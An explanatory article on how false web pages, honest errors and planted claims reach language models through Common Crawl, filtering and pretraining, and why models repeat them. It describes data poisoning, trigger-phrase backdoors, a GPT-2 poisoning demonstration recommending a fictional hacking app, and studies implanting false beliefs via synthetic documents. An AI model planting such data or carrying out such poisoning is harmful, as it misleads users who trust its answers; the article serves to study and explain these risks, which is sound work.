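# False information from the open web in language-model training data: deliberate planting and honest error

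## How does a false web page end up in a chatbot's answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish, and some of it is false. People sometimes publish falsehoods to change what chatbots tell their users. Others make honest mistakes or write propaganda for human readers, and the models learn from that too. A model that has learned from a false page can later repeat its claims in an answer, usually with no sign of where they came from.

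Developers who assemble training text mostly treat false pages as a data-quality problem. Planted pages are also a security problem, but developers can seldom tell from the text alone whether a false page was planted or is an honest mistake.

In an invented example, settlers founded the town of Tarnwick in 1842. The owner of a small local-history site mistypes the year as 1824 and publishes the page.

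### From the page to the archive

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, must then reach the site. Some AI developers run their own crawlers, but the best-known public source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, which anyone can download for free. The full archive holds more than 10 petabytes and, by Common Crawl's own count, over 300 billion pages. The crawl released for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages.

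Researchers in many fields use the archive, but its most prominent use is now training language models. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may well be higher, since some developers disclosed nothing about their data. More recent models also use it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training text includes Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that web text from Common Crawl and other suppliers makes up 40% of the training data for a 501-billion-parameter model.

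Common Crawl's archive is a non-random sample of the web. Common Crawl ranks domains by "harmonic centrality", a score that is higher for domains that can be reached from the rest of the web through fewer links. Domains with high scores are more likely to be included, and the crawler copies more of their pages. Baack, who interviewed the staff, reports that in 2023 the crawler chose from about 25 billion addresses, and that about half of each crawl went to addresses it had already visited. New pages also get in. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, count 0.7 billion never-visited addresses in a crawl of 2.14 billion pages.

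Nobody at Common Crawl checks the founding date. The organisation deliberately leaves content alone, including hate speech, so that researchers can study the web as it is. Its staff intervene by hand only to keep out spam. The blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data* concludes that someone can plant text in a model's training data simply by posting it publicly, without breaking into anything. It seems right that no special access is needed, but a public post won't necessarily be collected. Few other sites link to the Tarnwick page, so the crawler may take months to visit it or may never do so. The same sentence on a large wiki would have a much better chance of being collected.

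### From the archive to the training text

If the crawler does visit the page, it saves mostly HTML, the page's code, and a developer first has to extract the readable text. *CuraWeb* (2026) does this with a tool called Resiliparse, which also removes headers, footers and advertising. Resiliparse does not reliably recover details such as the publication date, so the pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) adds a second tool. The sentence about Tarnwick therefore loses much of what a human reader would use to judge it, such as the site's homemade look, the page's age, and perhaps a footer line asking visitors to report mistakes.

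Filtering comes next. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best case to follow, because its developers released the data and the code along with the model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, the latest from the end of 2024. They then worked through these steps:

1. Simple rules dropped spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, documents full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English. That left 38.8 billion.
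2. Exact de-duplication, which compares a short fingerprint of each text, removed identical copies and left 12.8 billion.
3. A search for near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, left 9.8 billion.
4. A last pass cut passages that recur across the collection, about 14% of the remaining text, and left 9.7 billion documents.
5. A classifier scored each document for quality, and the team drew 3.15 billion documents for training, with a preference for high scores.

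Those 3.15 billion documents supply 76% of the text for Olmo 3's first stage of training. Other developers report cuts on a similar scale. Removing exact copies alone reduced Beam's collection from 245 billion pages to 97 billion, and CuraWeb's from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of such pipelines as largely the same everywhere.

Only about one document in eighty makes it through Olmo 3's whole pipeline. The Tarnwick page has a better chance than that because it is in plain English, is not spam, and breaks none of the first set of rules. Many of the documents removed later are extra copies, and about a third of the 9.7 billion documents that remain after de-duplication go into training.

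The quality score does not keep false pages out either, because it does not measure truth. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to prefer text that resembles chatbot conversations and the plain-language explanations on a Reddit forum. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, not as the document's intrinsic quality. Swapping two digits in a year barely changes such a score, which is one reason filters of this type remove little false information.

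De-duplication can matter more, in a slightly odd way. From each group of near-identical documents, Olmo 3's procedure keeps the one that the crawler fetched last. If the site's owner corrects the date before a later crawl, the corrected page should displace the wrong one. But if somebody copies a correct page and changes only the year, the false copy can displace the true original. (The procedure works on 32 separate batches, so either thing happens only when both versions land in the same batch.)

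### From the training text to the answer

The page now enters pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable. On this page, "Settlers founded Tarnwick in" is followed by 1824, so training makes 1824 more probable after those words. The procedure does not mark the sentence as true or false.

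A 500-token page would be about one part in twelve billion of Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Developers repeat text that they rate highly, though, so the page may appear in training more than once. Beam's training went through its English web text one and a half times on average.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any piece of text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using far less data. Olmo 3's post-training used example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on factual errors, concludes that general-purpose models learn most of their facts in pretraining, and that post-training on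 example answers mainly teaches them to follow instructions. Post-training will therefore probably not change the wrong date unless one of the examples concerns Tarnwick.

A user asks when settlers founded the town, and the chatbot answers 1824.

### Three causes of one wrong answer

The route just described is one of three that can produce that answer, and the user cannot tell from the answer alone which one did.

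Many chatbots can look up web pages while they answer, which is called retrieval. Even if the training text contained nothing about Tarnwick, or contained the right date, a chatbot could run a search, open the local-history page and take 1824 from it. The page could be an hour old. A model that relies on its training alone could not use such a recent page, because every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains no documents, or almost none. The cutoff for Olmo 3's web pages is 31 December 2024.

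Wang and colleagues treat retrieval as a way to improve accuracy by basing answers on outside knowledge. They also warn that RETRO, an early system, could perform worse if its database contained inaccurate text. Errors from retrieval are easier to fix than errors from pretraining. Once the site's owner corrects the page, the next search can find the right date, but a model that learned 1824 in pretraining keeps that error until its developer changes the model.

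The remaining possibility is that no page gives 1824 and the model guessed. This is hallucination in the narrow sense. Wang and colleagues point out that some writers use the word for any false output, but that usage doesn't help much in tracing a falsehood to its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

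Kalai and colleagues prove that training of this kind leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Their argument turns a language model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as an error otherwise. The classifier is tested on a mix of half true statements and half random errors. The model's rate of false output must be at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification on that test. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spellings from bad ones and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, and the founding dates of small towns mostly don't either. The argument implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

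Post-training does not reliably fix this. Most tests that developers use award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the training text to increase error rates further.

Absorbing and guessing are not perfectly distinct. Base models tend to get a date wrong when it appears on only one obscure page, so a model may have been trained on a page that gives 1824, retained no usable trace of it, and still be guessing when it answers.

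### What the author of the page intended

The wrong date in this example was a typing mistake. It could also have appeared for other reasons, which researchers call by different names.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | A false statement that someone publishes without any intent to deceive | The owner of the history site types 1824 for 1842 |
| Propaganda written for people | Deliberately false or slanted text for human readers, which models may also absorb | A political party's site moves the founding to 1824 so that its supporters' ancestors seem to have arrived first |
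| Planted falsehood | A false statement that someone publishes in order to change what language models say | The tourist office posts 1824 on dozens of sites so that chatbots will call Tarnwick the oldest town in the county |
| Data poisoning | Deliberately altering or adding training data to change a model's behaviour | Someone slips a hundred questions and answers with the date 1824 into a public data set for post-training |
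| Backdoor | A planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is in the prompt | The model answers 1842, except to users whose question contains a certain nonsense word |

The categories overlap. Data poisoning includes planting a falsehood that gets into a training collection, and it can also install a backdoor. But a planted falsehood that reaches chatbots only through retrieval does not poison any training data.

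Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes how a group of scientists posted findings in 2024 about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. They also invented the authors' names and a funder called the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Chatbots went on to describe the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The chatbots could have learned the claim in training or retrieved it from the web when answering. *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes a small demonstration of data poisoning. Its author mixed 100 copies of a plug for a fictional hacking app into about 50,000 question-and-answer pairs and used them to post-train GPT-2, an old and small model. The model then recommended the app even to a user who wanted a flight to New York.

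The text a model is trained on does not record whether the author of a false page was lying or mistaken. If a careless historian, a political party and a tourist office all publish the same sentence, the training program makes the same adjustment for each of them. Forty new sites carrying the same wrong date within a week may be a sign that someone planted it, but exact de-duplication reduces forty identical pages to one before training begins. To find out why the date is there, an investigator has to look outside the training text, at the site, its owner and whatever else the same person has published.

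## Why does a model repeat a false statement it has read?

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was p, the penalty, called the loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 90% costs it about 0.1, and one to which it gave 1% costs 4.6. The average over the training text is the cross-entropy, which Kalai and colleagues write as follows:

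L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence adds to the loss in the same way as a true one. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

### A hundred documents about Tarnwick

Suppose that Tarnwick has become better known, and 100 documents in a training collection give the year of its founding. Of these, 75 give the right year, 1842, and 25 give the wrong one, 1824. For simplicity, treat the year as a single token. A model that gives 1824 a probability of 25% has an average loss of 0.56 on that token. A model that gives it only 1% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.16 because its loss is high on each of the 25 false documents. Training would therefore push the second model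 towards 25%.

The documents also differ in style, and the wrong year is much more common in one style than in the other.

| Kind of document | Documents | Documents with 1824 | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-style | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Forum-style | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 25 | 25% |

A model that uses a document's style as a clue can lower its loss from 0.56 to 0.37 by giving the wrong year, 1824, a probability of 7% in text that reads like an encyclopedia and 67% in text that reads like a forum thread. It will then favour the right year after a formal question and 1824 after a chatty one full of slang, even though three-quarters of the documents are correct. If it always outputs the likelier answer, it will answer the chatty question with 1824 every time.

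Real base models seem to come fairly close to matching frequencies in this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that if raising or lowering a whole group of a model's probabilities would reduce its loss, training should already have made that change. A model is called calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be the case. Kalai and colleagues also reprint an OpenAI chart in which the base version of GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after reinforcement learning is less so. Post-training also teaches a model to answer in a fairly uniform manner, which probably weakens the effect of a user's style, though I know of no reason to expect the effect to vanish.

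### How often a fact has to appear

The example assumes the model has learned from all 100 documents. Whether it has depends on how often they appear in training and how close together.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a model learns and forgets facts during pretraining. They took partly trained copies of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and continued the pretraining with 120 added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages went in once, some ten times word for word, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. The probability the model gave to the facts in a passage jumped after each appearance, then fell as the model trained on other text. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the appearance erased roughly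 the same share of the gain.

A model therefore learns a fact through many small gains, each of which starts to fade immediately. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold": if a fact's appearances are further apart than this, the model never learns it, however long it trains. So no fixed number of appearances is enough. They extrapolated the threshold from the forgetting curves and expect it to differ between kinds of fact. The threshold was much shorter when they trained on smaller batches of text.

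Exact copies raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did at first, but the effect faded faster, and by the end the two had raised them by similar amounts. De-duplication also removes exact copies, so a false claim that many people retell in their own words is more likely to last than one they copy and paste.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how often the question's subject and answer appear together in the training text. They trained 12 small models, of up to a billion parameters, on English Wikipedia, after labelling which person, place or thing each passage mentions so that they could count these pairings. Their models answered 7.4% of the questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, got 13.9% overall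 and 74% on the frequent pairings. Larger models know many more rare facts than these do, but I expect their accuracy still rises with frequency.

A false statement that appears on a single page will probably leave no usable trace, as with the lone local-history site. If it appears often enough to be learned, the number of true statements about the same subject also matters. Suppose 20 pages give the wrong founding date for a small town and three give the right one. The wrong date then has 87% of the mentions. If 20 pages gave the wrong date for a capital city and 10,000 gave the right one, the wrong date would have 0.2%. Rarely mentioned facts are the most vulnerable because few true statements compete with the false ones, though only experiments can show how many false pages it takes in practice.

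### Misconceptions that many people repeat

Well-known subjects have a different weakness, in that many people can be wrong about them in the same way. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrasted it with a simple failure to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. GPT-3 did not get that number from a body of web text, so better learning should remove the mistake, but it should also make imitative falsehoods more frequent when the model is learning from the web.

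Their test, also called TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those that it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 similar ones without trying them on the model first. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" qualified. They scored separately whether an answer was informative.

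The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of the 250 they answered. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person's. Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

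There is an obvious objection. Lin and colleagues chose more than half of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so the questions might exploit some quirk of that model, such as trouble with odd phrasing. They tested this in three ways:

- The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in choosing the questions, also got worse with size.
- When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.
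- Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

I find this fairly convincing evidence that phrasing was not the cause, but it is indirect, because none of the three tests involved searching the training text for the misconceptions.

Scores today are higher but hard to interpret. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but in a version of the test where the model rewrites its answers using retrieved documents. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the model would answer from training alone. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, where the test's questions and answers have got into training data.

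Lin and colleagues released a revised version in 2025 that offers two answers to each question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of those answers, such as their length and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. It picked the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the questions are about popular myths, so the answer containing "not" is often the true one. In May 2026, the top score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the developers of the strongest models have probably stopped submitting results there.

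A high score may also mean only that developers have dealt with the famous cases. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors of this type, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can collect examples of those, but they probably have none about Tarnwick.

### What is true and what sounds true

Training text also teaches a model what true statements tend to look like, and a model can rely on that instead of the facts. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) from two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus.

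Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, each followed by its correct label. Next came a claim that was either surprisingly true or a common misconception. For example, a day on Mercury does last longer than its year, so a model that tracks the facts would label that claim true, while one that tracks how plausible a claim sounds would label it false. Both models would have labeled every example in the prompt correctly, so the examples don't establish whether the labels should reflect truth or plausibility.

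As training went on, the checkpoints switched back and forth between the two kinds of behaviour, often abruptly, instead of moving steadily from the second to the first. Their results on ten ordinary test sets stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in other tests. In an arithmetic test with a misleading pattern in the examples, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from 81% to zero and climbed back to 81.7% within 40 billion tokens of a run of trillions. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. A single further training step changed almost nothing, so random variation from one step to the next is not the cause. Wen and colleagues suggest that different internal mechanisms compete for limited capacity and that the recent training text may determine which one prevails.

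The test measures how a base model continues a list of labelled claims, which is quite different from how a chatbot answers a question. Still, it suggests that a model that has learned a fact will not always use it when a more plausible falsehood is available. Whether a model repeats a falsehood therefore seems to depend on how plausible it sounds as well as on how many pages contain it.

### Learning which sources to trust

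In the account so far, the model uses the source of a statement only as a clue to what text comes next. It could in principle also learn more from sources that have proved reliable than from others. Training might encourage this, because the contents of a good encyclopedia help to predict far more other text than the contents of a bad forum do.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built a small artificial world to find out. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text included definitions that tied a string to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and stood for two sources. Further training of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters,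 then went through two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the second tag never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, with either tag, and with no questions or answers.

All the definitions in the second stage were correct, and nothing in that stage showed which tag to prefer. Yet the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much it learned from each source later. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It was larger when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, and when the sources' records were more consistent. It also grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion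 parameters.

One result from the direct test does not fit. The model retained new definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this. When they trained the model on all the data together instead of in two stages, it retained definitions with the reliable tag better than those with the unfamiliar one.

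The unreliable source also kept some influence. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about people whom that source had misidentified than on questions about people with no definition, even though the source's record in that stage was uniformly bad. The model therefore discounts bad sources but falls well short of ignoring them. The discount also depends on the source's track record. A source can lose influence if its false statements conflict with the rest of the training text, but a false claim on an otherwise accurate site would benefit from the site's good record, whether the owner mistyped a date or somebody planted the claim.

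Models do seem to learn something about how credible real sources are. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examined models that process both images and text, and found that their learned credibility ratings for eight news outlets correlate with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site. The sample is small, and the site's ratings are disputed.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a document's credibility affects how well a model learns its claims, and mostly found that it doesn't. For each false fact, they had a language model write 40,000 supporting documents, mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained an already post-trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Different versions of the documents cited real and respected institutions, invented ones, or none, but the choice made no difference to how far the model's answers later agreed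 with the false fact. Replacing technical language with lay language weakened the effect on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. The model's agreement depended on whether the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another.

The two studies may be compatible. Each tag in the artificial world was either always reliable or always unreliable on exactly the kind of statement at issue, while a respected institution's name is a much vaguer signal. It also seems possible that 40,000 documents in agreement outweigh the effect of giving each one slightly less weight. Either way, I wouldn't rely on a model's ability to distinguish reliable sources to keep out a claim that many pages repeat.

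### Documents that call themselves false

A more direct signal would be a label on the document saying that it is untrue. The web has many pages like this, including satire, fiction and articles that debunk a rumour. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every training document. The plainest version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. Another called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The longest listed the document's false statements.

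The notices weakened the effect of training only for what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect for more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, even though the model could interpret the notices. When the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and recognised the documents as false. The experiments don't show whether the model failed to use that ability during training, or used it and the false claim had its effect anyway.

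The training objective makes the result less surprising. A notice of 20 tokens precedes a document of about 500, and the loss still rewards the model for predicting each of those 500. In principle, the model could learn that such claims appear only after such a notice, just as it can learn to expect 1824 in forum threads, but it evidently learned something broader.

The researchers did succeed with one arrangement, in which they put the material into chat form and began each chat with an instruction that stated the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model's answers no longer reflected the falsehood. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a plain document, which is the form web pages take.

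The test was harsh because each of the 40,000 documents carried a notice and then asserted the claim at length below it. A normal fact-check states the rumour once or twice and spends the rest of the page correcting it, so training on it should also strengthen the correction. The result applies more directly to satire and fiction, which keep up the pretence throughout. In TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction.

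Labels in a prompt influence a model more than they did in this training, but the effect is erratic. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and varied the source's stated accuracy. By the paper's measure of deference, Google's Gemma went along with the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated accuracy at similar rates. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), both models tested moved towards a hint even when the stated accuracy of its source was 0%.

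Developers can train this kind of response on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. With 10,000 facts in the training set, the model accepted 86% of new facts inside the tag, up from 9%. So a model can learn to treat marked text as true. Ordinary web pages have no such dependable marker, and pretraining does not reward a model for looking for one.

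### Guesses that need no false text

Models also produce false statements that appear nowhere in their training text, and the theory of how these arise explains why cleaner data would not remove them.

The first version of the argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. By that method, the share of birthdays that occur exactly once in a collection of text estimates the share of birthdays in further text of the same kind that the collection lacks. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to birthdays it has not seen, so it will produce new birthdays at about that rate. It cannot work out which dates are right, and each person has 364 possible wrong ones, so nearly all of its new birthdays will be false. As *Innovation* (2026) restates the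 result, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals, under certain assumptions, the share of probability that belongs to facts it has not seen.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this to errors of every kind through its link between generating text and telling valid statements from errors. Without its extensions for prompts, the bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

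where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because wrong dates so greatly outnumber right ones, and δ is small for the reason given earlier. If a birthday never appeared in training, a classifier can do no better than a coin toss. The misclassification rate is then close to a half, and the bound on the error rate is close to 100%. For a much-discussed date such as Einstein's birthday, models seldom make a mistake.

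The proof does not cover false training text. Kalai and colleagues treat it as a separate cause of error, which they call by the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and offer no theorem for it because they regard the effect as self-evident. They also do not think that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. The bound applies to base models because pretraining makes them match their training text.

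Repeating a question is a simple way to tell a guess from a falsehood absorbed in training. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is typical of guessing. A model trained on many pages with 1824 would give that year repeatedly, and other developers' models trained on the same pages might too. The method isn't conclusive. If a model gives 1824 a probability of only 25%, its sampled answers will also vary, and a model can guess the same wrong answer every time if that answer looks typical. For an open model such as Olmo 3, an investigator can also search the training text.

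Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and should penalise mistakes to match. If the threshold were 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer, gain one for a right answer, and score zero for "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability over many possible birthdays would then do better to abstain. The scheme would do much less to stop a model from repeating a falsehood it has absorbed, because a model that has read the same wrong date on page after page may give it a probability of 95%, and would still answer.

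## Does it matter whether the false statements agree with one another?

Suppose 160 web pages give a founding date for Tarnwick. Sixty have the right year, 1842, and 100 have a wrong one. If the wrong pages are spread evenly over 50 different years, each wrong year appears on only two pages, and the right year is by far the most common. If all the wrong pages give 1824, that year outnumbers the right one by 100 to 60.

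Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, so the model should give 1842 a probability of about 37.5% in both cases. In the scattered case each wrong year gets 1.25%, so a chatbot that outputs its most likely answer will output 1842. In the coordinated case 1824 gets 62.5%, so the chatbot will output 1824. A chatbot that picks answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would be wrong 62.5% of the time in either case. But a user who asked it ten times would probably see 1842 most often in the scattered case and 1824 most often in the coordinated one.

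A little disagreement among the wrong pages is enough to keep the right answer ahead. If they split evenly between 1824 and 1814, the right year still leads by 60 pages to 50. It falls behind only if at least 61 wrong pages give the same year. If the errors were spread evenly over 50 different wrong years, it would take 3,000 wrong pages, or 98% of the total, to tie with the right year. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives the general rule for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. If there are c possible answers and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer loses its lead when the error rate reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two possible answers and 99.9% for a thousand.

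Experiments with image classifiers support this. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. The best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. The researchers then made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 unreliable labels for each reliable one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. They modelled the errors as random and did not consider an adversary.

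### Random noise and malicious errors

Computer scientists studied this contrast in the 1980s, using a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees examples with yes-or-no labels and chooses a rule from a fixed set. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule is wrong on no more than a small share ε of future examples. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official who searches every traveller's luggage for a while and then has to recognise smugglers by sight.

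Sometimes the official overlooks a smuggler's stash, or finds contraband that somebody else has hidden in an innocent traveller's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Take a rule that is truly wrong on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

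d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the correct rule d is zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Any rule with an error above ε disagrees with more than η + ε(1 − 2η). The correct rule therefore has the fewest disagreements in the long run, provided that η is below one half. Noise only narrows the gap, and a learner can make up for a narrower gap with more examples. With N candidate rules and a permitted failure probability of δ, a sufficient number of examples is

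m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

If 30% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.3), (1 − 2η)² is 0.16, so the learner needs 6.25 times as many examples as the formula gives for clean labels. If 45% are wrong, it needs 100 times as many.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li replace the random process with an adversary. With a fixed probability, the adversary substitutes an example of its choice for an honest one. It knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can then guarantee an error of at most ε unless the share of malicious examples is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%, and more data does not raise it. A learner that can tolerate 30% random noise, given 6.25 times the data, therefore cannot guarantee an error of at most 5% when 5% of the examples are malicious.

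A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose two rules agree on everything except one question, which makes up 5% of honest examples. Among 2,000 honest examples, 100 concern that question, all labeled "yes". An adversary adds 100 copies of the same question labeled "no", which is 4.8% of the new total of 2,100. The labels for that question are now evenly split. The split would be the same if the right answer were "no" and the adversary had added the "yes" labels. If the learner collects ten times as much data, the adversary's examples increase in proportion, and the split stays even.

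A learner can reduce the damage by answering with probabilities. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that this can halve the unavoidable error, which raises the limit for a 5% error from 4.8% to 9.1%. In the example, the learner would answer "yes" half the time and be wrong on 2.5% of cases, though it still could not tell which answer was right.

When there are only two labels, each question has only one possible wrong label, so false labels for it always agree. The two theorems differ in where the errors fall. Random noise corrupts about the same share of labels on every question, so the right label usually keeps its majority on each, while an adversary can concentrate all the errors on one question. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that if chance selects the examples and an adversary can change only their labels,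 a learner needs no more data than it does against random noise. Blanc shows that if the adversary can also choose which labels to change, a learner that commits to definite answers cannot guarantee an error below twice the share of corrupted labels, even with unlimited data.

### Why the theory is only an analogy

These theorems assume that honest examples come independently from one source and that a fixed rule labels them correctly. But web pages copy from one another, and people ask chatbots about topics in different proportions from those in which websites cover them. Kearns and Li also want the learner to find the true rule behind the noisy examples, and they say explicitly that it should not "fit the noise", whereas a language model in pretraining lowers its loss by fitting the noise, including false pages.

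The 4.8% limit therefore does not measure how much false text a language model can tolerate. It also concerns the average error over all questions, whereas someone who asks about Tarnwick needs only one answer. If a question makes up a millionth of the honest data, the same proof applies when only about a millionth of the data is malicious. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between generating text and classifying it, but this does not extend the limit to language models because their result assumes error-free training text.

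The argument about evenly split evidence seems to apply here too. If equal numbers of pages give 1842 and 1824, and the two groups otherwise look alike, no learner can tell from those pages which year is right.

### An experiment with contradictory mathematics

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how agreement among false statements affects small language models. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random mistake, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

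For each problem Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced, 12 on average for random mistakes, and added up the probabilities the model gave them. The score is the right solution's share of the total:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of all P(wrong))

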